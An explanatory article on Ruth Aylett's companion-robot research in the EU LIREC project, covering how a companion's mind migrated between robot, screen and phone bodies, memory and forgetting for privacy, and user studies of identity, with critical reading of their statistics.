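# Ruth Aylett's research on companion robots and the LIREC project

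## What was the LIREC project, and what was Ruth Aylett's part in it?

LIREC (Living with Robots and Interactive Companions) was a European research project that ran from 2008 to 2012. Ruth Aylett, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, studied companion robots as part of it. These robots live or work alongside the same people for a long time. They interact socially, by greeting people, talking to them and remembering things about them, and usually do some useful job as well. LIREC's researchers also worked with animated characters on screens and phones, and they used the word *companion* for any robot or screen character designed to interact with the same people over a long period. A companion's *embodiment*, or body, is the physical or graphical form through which it senses and acts. This could be a robot, a large screen or a phone.

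### Aylett's research career

Aylett worked with robots early in her career, then stopped for some years. According to her Heriot-Watt University staff biography, *Ruth Aylett BSc, MBCS, CEng*, she led the AI group at the National Advanced Robotics Research Centre in Salford at the start of the 1990s, and from 1992 she worked on co-operating robots at Salford University. In 1998 she moved to the university's new Centre for Virtual Environments, where she combined artificial intelligence with interactive 3D graphics. She became Professor of Intelligent Virtual Environments there in 2000 and moved to Heriot-Watt in 2004.

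Her graphical characters were mostly for teaching. Between 2001 and 2012 she led three EU projects (VICTEC, eCIRCUS and eCUTE) that used them to teach against bullying, with a program called FearNot!, and to train people to be sensitive to other cultures. The characters had to make users feel empathy, so much of the research concerned emotion. Heriot-Watt University's *Selected Publications*, which Aylett annotated herself, includes a 2006 paper she wrote with João Dias and Ana Paiva on a planner driven by emotion. (A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal.) Paiva led LIREC's work in Lisbon, and she and Aylett had been publishing together since at least 2004.

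Aylett says in that list that she worked only with graphical characters until LIREC brought her into human-robot interaction in 2008. She stayed in the field, with projects on an empathic robot tutor and a robot that helps autistic adults practise social interaction. Holyrood's *Ruth Aylett* describes her as a professor emeritus and joint author of a popular book, *Living with Robots* (2021).

### The problem with first meetings

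When LIREC began, researchers had mostly tested social robots and screen characters in short sessions, often in a first encounter, and with one body each. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, LIREC objected to this practice because of the *novelty effect*, the extra interest people show in a new device, which soon fades. Someone who meets a robot for half an hour may rate it highly out of curiosity, and the rating doesn't show whether they would still like it after a month in the same room.

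Some evidence supported the objection. In *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI and Verbal Strategies*, Deshmukh, Lohan and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier study by Sung and colleagues in which some participants stopped using their robot once the novelty had worn off. They add that even long-term studies usually consisted of repeated short sessions in a controlled setting, rather than a robot running all day among people who had other things to do.

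LIREC aimed to develop a theory of long-term companions, build companions based on it, test them in real social settings and turn the results into guidelines for designers. The EU funded it under grant number 215554, with €8.2 million for a planned four years, according to CORDIS's *EU project to bridge emotional gap between robots and humans*. Peter McOwan of Queen Mary, University of London coordinated it. He told CORDIS at the outset that companionship mattered for elderly and lonely people, and that companions might also mentor students or check on how someone was doing at home. He also warned that if people bonded with a machine, researchers would have to treat their feelings with care, so the partners planned ethical guidelines for their experiments.

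### Who did what

According to Paiva's *The LIREC Project (2008-2012)*, the project had ten partners in seven countries: six universities, two research institutes and two companies. Aylett was a principal investigator, one of the senior researchers responsible for part of the work, but she did not lead the project. Her group's companion depended heavily on what other teams built.

The partners describe their shares of the work in *Exploring and Designing our Future Robot Companions*, a documentary by FoAM, a Belgian member of the consortium. Paiva explains that her group at the Lisbon institute INESC-ID supplied the *agent mind*, the software that holds a companion's goals, emotions, personality and memory and chooses its actions. The group also made companions for games. One used a robot called iCat to play chess with children, with software from Queen Mary that recognised emotion in the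 child's face. Another played the board game Risk with several people at once.

Wrocław University of Technology in Poland built robot bodies, including EMYS, an expressive head, and FLASH, which has a torso and hands on a two-wheeled base. Krzysztof Tchoń, who spoke for the Polish group, gave Lisbon and Queen Mary much of the credit for making the head convincing. His engineers had designed fairly static expressions, which Paiva's group reworked with techniques from cartoon animation, using Disney and *The Muppet Show* as models.

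At the University of Hertfordshire, Kerstin Dautenhahn's team studied home companions in an ordinary-looking house fitted with more than 40 sensors, so that a robot could detect the doorbell, a boiling kettle or an open fridge. Dautenhahn had found that people relaxed there and could more easily picture owning such a robot. Her colleague Kheng Lee Koay designed the team's main robot, Sunflower, which communicates through sound, light and movement.

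The Swedish institute SICS ran long-term studies of how people spend time with robots outside the laboratory, and looked for design ideas in them. Two other universities worked on relationships. In Budapest, Ádám Miklósi's group studied dogs, reasoning that dogs live successfully with people without resembling them and that robots are far from human sophistication anyway. Miklósi thought one trait worth copying was a puppy's visible interest in people, which it shows by looking at their eyes and following them around. Psychologists at Bamberg compared people's relationships with each other to their relationships with companions. Carsten Zoll reported that users cared most about controlling the interaction and their data, and that they did not yet trust companions much.

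In LIREC, Aylett's group at Heriot-Watt worked on companions for the workplace, in a programme it called Spirit of the Building. Early planning notes in FoAM's *LIving with Robots and InteractivE Companions* list three companions: a mobile robot for a team in a laboratory, a personal guide to the campus, and a character for gossip and chat on a large screen in a social area. With the Lisbon team, the group also wrote the software that connects one agent mind to different bodies.

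### Robots and screen characters

LIREC brought together specialists in robots and in screen characters, who had largely worked apart. Wallace, Kriegel and Aylett explain in *Migrating Artificial Companions* why the project included both. A robot can fetch and carry, but it cannot easily follow its owner from home to work because it runs short of power and has trouble moving about and working out where it is. A character on a phone goes wherever the phone goes but cannot pick anything up. Dave Griffiths, who made an online game for the project, adds in the documentary that a screen character's program has a great deal of information about the character's world, because the user joins it there, whereas a robot has to interpret the user's world.

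The project's answer was *migration*, the transfer of a companion from one body to another, which leaves the first body empty. Aylett describes the intended use in the documentary. A visitor enters the building, and a character on a panel by the door offers to show the way. The character jumps into the visitor's phone, gives directions to the office, and then jumps into the robot there. This is only worth doing if the visitor recognises the same companion in the panel, the phone and the robot. Wallace and colleagues use *identity* to mean the features that persist across bodies and let a user recognise the companion. They say LIREC had about 20 robots and virtual platforms, and they count the open-source software that worked across them as one of the project's main legacies. That software operates each body through *competencies*, small programs that each handle one ability, such as speaking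 or navigating.

There was already reason to think that people would treat the bodies differently. In *How Do You Like Me In This*, Márquez Segura, Kriegel and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments that compared a robot in the room with a film or graphical version of it. Users always preferred the robot in the room, but its effect on their behaviour was mixed. Players found chess against a robot more fun. In a health interview, people spent longer with the robot and viewed it more favourably, but told it less about themselves. People solving a puzzle felt more warmly towards a robot beside them but did no better at the puzzle. People were more likely to obey an instruction to throw a book into a bin when the robot was physically present than when it appeared on video.

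### Sarah, the office companion

Aylett's group named its companion Sarah, and also called it Team Buddy after its role. Deshmukh and colleagues, including Aylett, describe a 1.2-metre-high robot with a Pioneer P3AT mobile base and a superstructure that carried a laptop, distance sensors, a camera and a Kinect sensor, which can track a person's body. The EMYS head, from Wrocław, sat on top and could look happy, sad or neutral. It resembles a turtle's head, and *Emys* is also the name of the European pond turtle. The designers wanted a face that was plainly a robot's to avoid the "uncanny valley", the bad reaction that near-human figures can provoke when their looks and behaviour do not match.

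Sarah spoke Scottish English in a synthetic female voice but could not understand speech. People replied on an Android tablet. Its six lead-acid batteries lasted about three hours and took about as long to recharge.

The robot did the work of a junior office assistant. It greeted people as they arrived, passed on messages from visitors and colleagues, and gave reminders from the staff's Google calendars. It carried the office phone on its body and drove to the nearest person when the phone rang. Webcams on the desks detected who was in. The robot also asked a few prepared questions, which changed each day, and waited at a fixed home position when it had nothing to do. Deshmukh and colleagues ran this version in an office for three weeks.

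In the documentary, Aylett worried that a robot serving a whole team might repeat what it learned about its members. Someone might tell it something in confidence, or it might pick up a fact from a Facebook page that the person did not want colleagues to know. Her earlier work on emotion offered part of a solution. The companion tagged each new memory with the strength of its simulated emotion at the time, so that strongly tagged memories were easier to retrieve, while a forgetting mechanism let detail fade. Aylett presented this as partly practical, since a robot's storage is finite, and partly ethical, since a robot cannot repeat what it has forgotten. But this does not reliably protect secrets, because a secret may well be told at an emotional moment, and the strong tag would then make it easier to retrieve.

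The screen version of Sarah had the same voice and an animated 3D model of the same head, shown on a 42-inch display with a Kinect underneath. A third version ran on a handheld device.

### Testing Sarah with a hidden operator

Márquez Segura and colleagues, a team from SICS and Heriot-Watt that included Aylett, compared the robot with the large screen in a *Wizard of Oz study*, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Researchers use this method to learn how people would behave with a machine that they cannot yet build or cannot afford to build. In this study, the operator stood in for the missing speech recognition. The operator sat behind a partition in another room, followed the session by live video and sound, and chose Sarah's replies from a script, typing a new sentence only when a participant said something unforeseen that a real system could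 plausibly have recognised.

The team recruited 42 people on the university campus, most of whom had never used a robot, and assigned each to one of the two bodies. The participant had to find an exam paper in an office, mark it and deliver it to a professor's mailbox, with Sarah's help. Sarah was attentive and accurate at first. Once the marking began, it interrupted with small talk, such as asking what the participant had eaten for breakfast, and then turned away to watch videos on a laptop. At the end it directed the participant to a box labelled "Trash" instead of the mailbox, and it admitted the mistake only if the participant kept questioning it. The team included the interruptions and the error to test whether people put up with more from a robot than from a picture of one.

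Technical faults spoiled four sessions, leaving 19 people for each body. In interviews, both groups said they would choose the robot, mainly for its physical presence or its *social presence*, the feeling of being in someone's company. But their ratings of the companion they had used, and of the interaction with it, did not reflect this preference. The team concluded that people with a task to do attend much more to a companion's behaviour than to its body, which would support the case for migration.

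A sample of 19 people per group is small for that conclusion, since it can easily miss a moderate difference. People in the screen group were also choosing a robot they had not worked with. Each participant spent about ten minutes with Sarah in a first meeting, and LIREC had set out to go beyond this kind of evidence.

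## How did a companion move from a robot to a screen?

LIREC's researchers had to decide what a companion should take with it when it changes bodies. Wallace and colleagues call this the most important question that migration raises, and answer that, from the user's point of view, the companion's identity migrates. They suggest that identity may include a similar appearance in each body, similar behaviour (such as how strongly the companion expresses emotion), and a memory of events that happened in several bodies.

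Software can do only part of this. If a robot shuts down and a screen lights up a moment later, the user may think that the companion has moved, or that one machine went off and another came on. Wallace and colleagues considered how to signal the difference an open problem. The engineers had the narrower task of transferring a companion's goals, emotions and memories to a body with quite different sensors and motors, in a form that the new body could use.

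### Three layers of software

According to FoAM's *Lirec Architecture*, a set of project notes, the software had to run on very different machines, reuse code across them and let a companion migrate between them while it was running. The partners found no existing robot software that suited a long-term companion on so many platforms. They built their own in three layers and kept the details of each body out of the top layer.

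The top layer is the agent mind. LIREC used FAtiMA, an emotional planner that João Dias and Ana Paiva described in 2005, and added more advanced memory. FAtiMA begins with *appraisal*, which converts an event into a change in the companion's simulated emotional state. Two companions can appraise the same event differently, and FoAM treats this as an important part of a companion's perceived personality. The emotional state then influences which actions the companion takes and how it appraises the next event.

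The project also gave FAtiMA a "theory of mind", meaning a model of each person or agent the companion has met. Each model has roughly the same structure as the companion's own mind. Before acting, the companion can use its model of a colleague to estimate how that colleague would feel about the action. The estimates should improve as the companion gathers information. The models are only one level deep, so they don't include what one colleague thinks about another.

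The bottom layer operates the hardware. Most of LIREC's robots used SAMGAR, a robotics framework developed within the project, and its phones used Android's own methods.

In *Robots meet IVAs*, Kriegel, Aylett and colleagues (2011) present CMION as an interface between mind and body. (An IVA is an intelligent virtual agent, or screen character.) CMION is short for Competency Management with ION, and ION is an earlier framework for simulating agents in virtual worlds. CMION manages each body's competencies and carries out migration.

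### One action, different bodies

The agent mind issues an action such as "greet this person" without specifying any movements. A competency manager in CMION then finds the plan a developer has prepared for that action in the current body. The plan lists the competencies to run. FoAM's table of competencies includes text-to-speech, lip synchronisation, face detection, path planning, obstacle avoidance, grasping an object and checking the battery. Few bodies need all of them, and the same competency may need a different program on each body.

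In Sarah's robot body, for example, the plan for greeting someone might be to locate the person, work out a route, drive there without hitting the furniture and turn the head before speaking. On a screen, the plan might instead be to detect a face, turn the animated head towards it and speak with the lips moving in time. The agent mind would issue the same action in both cases.

This division lets a mind enter a body it has never used. Wallace and colleagues explain that, for this to work, the software has to describe each body's sensors and moving parts in general terms. CMION can also load competencies when a companion needs them. But the plans are written in advance, which limits what a companion can do with a new body. If no plan uses a robot's arm, the arm stays idle, even if it might be useful. Preparing plans for the project's many platforms took considerable work.

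### The move, step by step

Kriegel and colleagues give the example of Sarah, a companion that moves from the office robot to the entrance screen to greet a visitor.

1. The planner selects migration as an action, just as it might select speaking or driving. Sarah has a visitor to greet and cannot do it from the office.
2. CMION looks up the network address of the entrance screen.
3. If a companion already inhabits the screen, the migration fails.
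4. If the screen is free, the software components that have something to transfer append their data. For the agent mind, this includes Sarah's goals and emotional state.
5. CMION sends the data as one XML file, a text file in which tags label each item. The software at the entrance acknowledges it.
6. The robot goes to sleep.
7. The screen wakes with Sarah's data and replaces the outdated knowledge of the surroundings. Sarah can now greet the visitor.

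The acknowledgement matters because a network can fail during a transfer. If the robot slept as soon as it had sent the file, a lost file could leave Sarah active in neither body. The check in step 3 prevents a second companion from loading into an occupied screen.

Step 7 is needed because some of the information a companion gathers applies only in the place where it was gathered. A visitor's name is the same in the office and at the entrance, but the position of the nearest desk, or of the person who was standing in front of the robot, is useless downstairs. A companion that kept those positions might address someone who is two floors away.

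The competencies raise a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues say that the whole top layer migrates because it does not depend on the body, but which competencies have to migrate depends on the two bodies involved. They therefore had the middle layer handle migration, since it deals with both the mind's requests and the body's abilities.

They prepared a live demonstration for a conference in Valencia in 2012. A visitor could use simple gestures to interact with a character on a monitor, then trigger its migration to a phone or tablet and continue interacting with it there. Both bodies were virtual, so the demonstration avoided the harder parts of moving into a robot, such as navigation.

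### What the companion remembered

A companion had to remember what happened in one body and act on it in the next, for example to pass on a message it had taken before moving. However, in *Memory and the design of migrating virtual agents*, Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues found no significant effect of memory on whether users perceived one consistent identity.

In *An Initial Memory Model for Virtual and Robot Companions Supporting Migration*, Ho, Lim and colleagues, including Aylett, drew on human memory to design a companion's memory with short-term and long-term stores. Short-term memory helps the companion focus on what is relevant to its current goals. In FoAM's version, it also holds those goals, along with plans and rules for action. Long-term memory holds *episodic* memories, which are records of particular events in the order they happened. The team wanted the companion to remember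 events that mattered to it or to the user, and to forget those that were ethically sensitive or had little long-term value.

One way of forgetting was *generalisation*, which replaces many similar events with a single pattern. Lim, Enz and colleagues, again with Aylett, built an early version, described in *Forgetting Through Generalisation* (2011). Their companion records each event as attributes such as who acted, what they did, the object involved, the time, and how desirable and praiseworthy the event was. In their example, it talks to a user called Amy, learns which fruit she likes and offers her a banana.

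The program looks for combinations of attributes that occur in at least four events. It starts with single values, such as Amy as the subject, and discards any that occur fewer than four times. It joins the remaining values into pairs, discards the rare pairs, and continues up to combinations of six. Discarding rare values early doesn't miss any frequent combinations, because a combination can't occur more often than its rarest part. In the Amy example, one combination of six attributes occurred five times, from which the companion could infer that talking to Amy was desirable. It could then use this general lesson without searching through every conversation.

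The program matched only identical values, so it would not count four offers of four different fruits as a pattern about fruit. Lim and colleagues, who called the work preliminary, planned to add a hierarchy of concepts to deal with this.

They also asked whether people wanted a companion that forgets. In one study, 64 people imagined living with a robot for six months and compared descriptions of different robots. They preferred human-like forgetting to a permanent memory, even when the permanent memory came with a reset function. In a second study, 20 people watched videos of a user talking to two versions of a screen character. One version could recite earlier conversations in full, while the other remembered only events that had drawn an emotional response from the user. Significantly more viewers found the selective version's conversation natural. Somewhat more liked the version that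 remembered everything, but that difference was not significant.

Lim and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer selective memory. The first study supports this, but the second supports it only for naturalness. All 84 people judged a description or a video, and someone who has to tell a robot the same thing twice may come to value a perfect memory more.

Moving these memories proved harder than storing them. A memory of a conversation with Amy is linked to other records, such as the goal that prompted it and the events before and after. An XML file lists items one after another, so the sending software has to write out every link and the receiving software has to rebuild it. If a link breaks, the companion may still have a record of the event but not of what it was about. In 2011 Kriegel and colleagues still counted episodic memory as unfinished. A year later, Wallace and colleagues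 included memory in the layer that migrates, but warned that memory grows with time and that moving all of it might be impractical.

### Private memories in public places

Aylett already worried that an office robot might repeat one colleague's secrets to another. Migration makes the problem worse, because the companion carries what it heard in one place to people in another. Sarah might learn in the office that someone is looking for a new job and then meet that person's manager at the entrance screen. FoAM warned in its 2012 account of the project documentary that migrating companions with long-term memories could leak enormous amounts of personal data. It considered the familiar worries about social networks and search engines minor by comparison.

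The design also creates a privacy risk, whatever the companion says. If the whole top layer migrates, as Wallace and colleagues say, a companion that guides a visitor from the visitor's own phone puts its memories of the office on a stranger's device. A safer design would send only what the task requires, here little more than the visitor's name and the route.

The project's main answer was deliberate forgetting. Generalisation could help with routine matters. Once the companion has reduced five conversations with Amy to the lesson that talking to her is desirable, it can forget what she said. But generalisation needs at least four events, so it would not remove a secret that someone tells once. FAtiMA's other new mechanism, activation-based forgetting, lets memories fade when the companion seldom uses them. That would eventually remove the secret, though perhaps not before the next trip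 to the entrance.

In *A Socially-Aware Memory for Companion Agents*, Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2009) tried a more direct approach, which they called situational forgetting. The companion protects the user's privacy by not disclosing sensitive data, and they demonstrated this in two test scenarios. This fits the office problem better, since a fact can be harmless in front of one person and damaging in front of another. But the companion still stores the facts it withholds, so this offers no protection if the memory file reaches the wrong device. The companion also has to recognise which facts are sensitive, and people often don't say when they are speaking in confidence.

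Automatic forgetting also raises the question of who decides what the companion keeps. In *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions from a human-centred perspective*, Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues, including Aylett (2011), used three major ethical theories to examine the memory of devices that autonomously record and store data about users and draw on it later. A program that forgets automatically is also autonomous, because it selects what to delete. The 64 people in the imagined-robot study preferred automatic forgetting to a reset function, but LIREC's psychologists had found that users cared a great deal about control over their data. A companion could let everyday details fade automatically and also give users a command to erase something at once.

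### Was migration necessary?

A drawback of migration is that the office robot is empty while Sarah is at the entrance, so nobody brings the phone when it rings. Kriegel and colleagues considered two alternatives that would avoid this: separate agents that exchange messages, and one agent that inhabits many bodies at once.

With separate agents, the robot would stay in the office and send the visitor's details to a different character at the entrance. This is simpler and gives the office more control over privacy, because the message need only contain a name and a time. But Wallace and colleagues count keeping the same identity as one of the key benefits of a migrating companion, and a user who meets two characters has to get to know each of them, however much information they share.

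Technically, though, the difference is smaller than the word "migration" suggests, because CMION also sends a very long message to software already installed on the receiving device. If two agents had the same voice, face and memories, and only one was active at a time, a user could hardly tell them from a single agent that moved. Migration is therefore worth the effort only where people care about dealing with the same companion. Someone who works with Sarah every day might care, but a visitor who needs directions once probably doesn't.

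In the second alternative, one Sarah would be in the office and at the entrance at the same time. This was impossible in CMION, where a character inhabited its bodies one at a time. Kriegel and colleagues doubted the idea of a single AI serving many groups of people.

This doubt no longer holds as a practical matter. Assistants such as ChatGPT serve a vast number of people at once with the same underlying model. The major assistants also now remember users from one conversation to the next, as Future Scouting's *When the machine remembers all about you #99* reports. LIREC was trying to build this kind of long-term memory, and *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024) still described it as an active area of research. Someone can start a conversation on a laptop and continue it on a phone without any migration, because the model and the memories are on the company's servers and each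 device only displays the conversation.

These assistants avoid part of Sarah's problem by keeping a separate memory for each account, so two strangers who use ChatGPT share a model but not the memories it keeps about them. Sarah was supposed to remember a whole team and talk to all of them through one robot, so its software had to decide which memories to use in front of whom. An assistant that joined several teams and remembered all their members would have to make the same decision for more people.

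## Did people think it was the same companion in a new body?

A migration succeeds only if the user believes that the companion has moved. A full test of this would let someone get to know a companion in one body, meet it in another and say whether it was the same one, but few of LIREC's experiments did so. The comparison of Sarah's robot and screen bodies tested whether people treat a companion differently because of its body, without any migration. Such a difference would make a convincing move harder.

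### Did Sarah's body matter?

Márquez Segura and colleagues predicted that people would rate the robot more highly than the screen, tolerate more from it and think it closer to a human in its ability to communicate. After the exam-marking task, participants rated Sarah on seven-point scales for qualities such as friendliness, reliability and trustworthiness. None of the reported ratings differed significantly between the two groups. Both groups enjoyed the session and found Sarah very capable of helping.

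In the interviews, the researchers described the other body to each participant and asked which of the two they would rather have used. Twenty-six of the 38 chose the robot. Of these, 15 had worked with the robot and 11 with the screen. Of the 34 people who gave reasons, 14 mentioned the robot's presence and 12 its movement. Some assumed it could pick things up or drive around, though in the experiment it stayed in one place. Twenty people answered a question about the robot moving around. Thirteen thought this would be useful, and seven found the idea scary.

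Sarah's small talk bothered the screen group more than the robot group. In the screen group, six of the 17 people who answered called the interruptions annoying and seven said they weren't annoyed. In the robot group, one of 15 called them annoying and 13 said they weren't annoyed. The screen group's counts may be off, because the paper's categories for that group add up to only 15 people. The questionnaire showed no difference between the groups in how friendly or disturbing people found Sarah, although the team suspected that some had read "disturbing" as "creepy". *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a survey of research on robots that adapt to their users, describes a result by Kontogiorgos and colleagues that is similar to the small-talk finding. After a system failed, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker.

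People also said they spoke more naturally to the robot. Thirteen people in the screen group had changed how they talked, for instance by speaking more slowly or in simpler sentences, compared with seven in the robot group. The team called this difference significant but did not name a test. Its significance is borderline if all 19 people in each group are counted.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the box marked "Trash". Ten people in the robot group and 13 in the screen group pointed out Sarah's mistake, while five in the robot group and three in the screen group put the exam paper in the box without questioning it. These figures do not account for the other seven participants. Some participants made excuses for Sarah, with one suggesting that Paul, the professor, might call his mailbox Trash. One person in each group thought Sarah had misled them on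 purpose.

The team attributed the similar ratings to the task and thought that people notice the body again only when someone asks them to reflect. They therefore advised that a companion that migrates between bodies should involve users in tasks, so that the differences between the bodies matter less. They predicted much larger differences in a similar experiment without a task, but did not run one. The advice is also hardest to follow with lonely people, for whom LIREC hoped companions would be most useful, because they may want company more than help with a job.

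Another weakness is that each participant used only one body and had to imagine the other. The researchers had practical reasons for this, and they worried that participants who used both would work out what the experiment was comparing. They acknowledged that imagining the other body may have favoured the robot. The similar ratings also differ from the findings of Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, cited in *Responsible Personalisation*, which found that a physical body improves people's perceptions of an agent compared with a virtual one.

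### Noticing the move

People need to realise that a companion has moved before they can judge whether it is still the same. Dautenhahn's group at Hertfordshire studied this problem for LIREC without Aylett. In July 2008, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues showed videos to 21 boys aged 11 to 14 for *A User Study on Visualization of Agent Migration between Two Companion Robots*. In the videos, a user asks a tall robot for a cup in a low cupboard. The companion moves into a shorter robot with a more versatile arm, fetches the cup and moves back.

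Each boy first saw one of three signals for the move on the robots' light panels. In one, a bar emptied on the first robot as another filled on the second. In another, a smiley face jumped across. In the third, lights flashed faster and faster on the first robot, then started on the second and slowed down. Before anyone explained the idea, the boys mostly thought the two robots were communicating. The smiley face conveyed migration best.

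Koay and colleagues concluded that their participants had a mental model of personalities moving between bodies, but most of the boys' unprompted answers don't support this. The boys' interpretation was also reasonable, because LIREC's software did migrate a companion by sending a message from one machine to another.

*The boy-robot should bark!* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2009) reports the group's discussions with about 180 children. To make migration easier to imagine, the researchers related it to characters the children knew from electronic toys and video games. The children's expectations depended on appearance in complicated ways. LIREC's software separated a companion's personality from its form, but Syrdal and colleagues warned that users may find it hard to do the same.

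Children who saw a migration with no explicit signal were divided over whether it was the same pet. *Robot Continuity across Embodiments* (Laity, Haring and Holthaus, 2025), a review of research on moving a robot's identity between bodies, describes a study of an artificial pet dinosaur by Gomes, Paiva, Márquez Segura and colleagues. The dinosaur stopped behaving in one body and started in the other. Forty-three per cent of the children thought there was one dinosaur and 40 per cent thought there were two. In a related study, children were more likely to see separate pets when both bodies were active at once, while a pause between them supported the impression of a single pet. In LIREC's own software, the robot goes to sleep before the screen wakes, which fits this finding.

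### The treasure hunt

Aylett's group tested whether a companion seems more like the same individual if it remembers what happened in its previous body. In *Do i remember you?* (Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues, 2013), 45 people went on a treasure hunt with a character that moved from a screen to a mobile phone to accompany them. They were split into three groups of 15 to test the effect of migrating the character's memory of the interaction. Characters with memory seemed more competent, but memory had no significant effect on whether people had a strong sense that it was the same character.

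With groups of 15, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so its result doesn't show that memory is irrelevant. If seven of 15 people recognised the same character when it had no memory, and 12 of 15 did when it had one, the difference would be a third of the group, which a designer would care about a great deal. Yet a standard test would not count that difference as significant, because gaps of that size turn up fairly often by chance in such small groups.

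The study also used no robots. Both bodies were graphical, so people may have recognised the character by other means, in which case memory would have added little. Memory could matter more when a companion moves from a wheeled robot to a phone and loses most of its appearance.

### Five weeks with three robots

A later Hertfordshire study, again without Aylett, used real robots and gave people time to get used to migration. In *Prototyping Realistic Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction for the Study of Agent Migration* (2016), nine adults aged 21 to 32 came to the university's robot house twice a week for five weeks. They acted out a story in which they had just acquired a companion that could move between a mobile Sunflower robot and a stationary one. Partway through, the mobile robot developed a fault and a technician took it away. This left the companion with only the stationary body, in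 which it couldn't carry things or approach the user. Later it moved into a loan robot, and finally the repaired original came back.

At the end, the researchers offered participants five possible reasons for thinking it was the same companion and asked which had been most important. Five people chose its ability to continue in one body a task it had started in another. Two chose its knowledge of their history together, and one chose its personalised way of seeking attention. Nobody chose the way it signalled its migration or its knowledge of their preferences. The paper records only these eight answers.

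Participants found the signals for migration significantly clearer over the sessions. Their ratings of whether they were dealing with the same companion also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.14), so the study only weakly supports its claim that people became surer of the companion's identity. Participants also knew from the first session that one companion would use several bodies, whereas the boys who watched the videos had to work this out for themselves.

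Some participants didn't like the arrangement and wanted the companion to control all its bodies at once, mainly because that would be more convenient. LIREC's software could not do this.

The preference for continued tasks is compatible with the null result from the treasure hunt. A companion can finish an errand that another robot began only if it remembers the errand. The user doesn't see that memory directly, but sees that the second robot knows what to do. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between what a system preserves, what evidence of this the user receives, and what the user then concludes about identity. By this reasoning, an intact account and chat history help only if they affect something the user notices.

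Laity and colleagues describe experiments by LIREC's Polish partners in which people watched videos and recognised their own companion by its behaviour alone, including after it had moved off screen into a very different body. A written label worked less well, as only 11 of 36 participants understood the owner's first initial when robots displayed it to show which companion was inside. Hindi (2026) notes in *Do robots need bodies?* that researchers frequently use videos in place of a physical robot. Viewers have little chance to become attached to the companion, and may be easier to persuade that it has moved.

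### A tutor that remembered

A good memory can also make a companion less likeable. Hastie, Lim and colleagues, including Aylett, tested a tutor called Susie with 36 pupils aged 11 and 12 (*I Remember You! Interaction with Memory for an Empathic Virtual Robotic Tutor*, 2016). EMOTE, a separate EU project on empathic robot tutors, funded the study, but Susie's physical body was an EMYS head, a type that LIREC's Polish partner had developed.

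Each pair of pupils first spent five minutes practising map reading with the robot at a touch-table. Susie estimated their mood from their faces and their progress, and adjusted its help to suit. The researchers then showed them Susie "teleporting" to a tablet. The robot went to sleep, and an animated version with the same voice and appearance woke up on the tablet. The pair took the tablet outside for a treasure hunt, following a route and answering questions about the places they reached.

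With half the pairs, Susie referred to the earlier session, for example by reminding the pupils that they had used the compass on the table and could use it again now. With the others, it only suggested using the compass. Pupils rated Susie on five-point scales before and after the hunt.

| Measure | With memory | Without memory | Significant difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 88.2% | 83.3% | No |
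| Route score, out of 11 | 9.89 | 9.22 | Yes |
| Time taken | 37.3 minutes | 34.8 minutes | No |
| Liked Susie, after the hunt | 3.83 | 4.33 | Yes |
| Found Susie soft-hearted, after the hunt | 3.83 | 4.33 | No |

Hastie and colleagues concluded that memory improved performance. Only the route score, which was 11 minus the number of times a pair strayed from the route, supports this statistically. The analysis overstates that evidence because it counts every pupil as a separate result, although each pair walked one route and got one score. The mean scores correspond to the nine pairs with memory straying ten times in total and the nine without straying 16 times. If each pair counts once, the difference is no longer significant.

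The pupils in the memory group also found the instructions significantly harder to follow. The researchers suggested that being asked to recall the earlier session gave them more to think about, and that the constant reminders made Susie seem like a hard taskmaster. This is plausible, but the memory group had already liked Susie slightly less before the hunt, with a mean rating of 4.11 against 4.33.

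The evidence on empathy is even less clear. The soft-heartedness rating fell significantly in the memory group, from 4.50 to 3.83. It fell less in the other group, from 4.67 to 4.33, and that drop was not significant. Susie may have seemed less empathic to both groups partly because the robot could respond to pupils' mood, while the tablet lacked the sensors to do so.

Hastie and colleagues assumed that the pupils saw the two Susies as the same, but did not ask them. They based this assumption on the matching voice and appearance, and on earlier studies that had found people could recognise one agent in several bodies. They also cited Aylett's treasure hunt as evidence that memory contributes to a consistent identity, although that experiment had found no significant effect of memory on identity.

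### Newer experiments

Laity and colleagues found few later tests of how people recognise a companion in a new body. They started with 18 papers from a 2024 review by Bransky and colleagues and added only two newer ones after searching up to March 2025. They judged behaviour and a consistent voice to be the most effective signs of identity, which fits the Hertfordshire and Polish results. They also said that nobody had tested whether identity lasts over the long term. The five-week study comes closest, but it included only nine people.

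An experiment at MIT separated a companion's memory from its recognisable identity. Tejwani, Katz and Breazeal (2021), in *Migratable AI*, asked 72 people to imagine going to a job interview. They talked to an Alexa assistant in a room set up as their home, then to a receptionist robot and finally to a smart TV in the waiting area. The robot and the TV took on the home assistant's look and voice, its memory of what the person had said (such as how they felt about the interview), both or neither, with 18 participants in each group.

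Software that estimates emotion from facial expressions registered the most joy when both identity and information moved, and the most anger when only the information moved. The paper reports these differences as significant, but its figures don't support that. With four groups, the test statistic must exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the paper gives 7.6 for joy and 3.2 for anger.

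In the interviews, one participant said they stopped trusting Alexa after the receptionist knew what they had told it. Another didn't want to reveal more because the agents seemed to share everything. If people don't recognise a companion in a new body, they may conclude from what it remembers that someone has passed on their private information. Making the companion recognisable could therefore make its memory more acceptable, even if memory does little to show people that it is the same companion.

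Recent researchers often call migration *re-embodiment*. In *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026), Ahire and colleagues tested an assistant that moved between a stationary device and a wearable one. People found the flexibility useful, though some disliked having to press a button to talk. This supports LIREC's practical case for migration, but it doesn't show that people felt they were with the same companion.

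In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), researchers put two characters, Ping and Pong, into one robot. When each character had its own part of the robot, nine of 12 people placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. When the characters shared the whole robot, seven of 12 people did the same, but this group did not reliably distinguish between the two locations. The groups were small, so the comparison is tentative, but it again suggests that people judge where a character is partly by what its body does.

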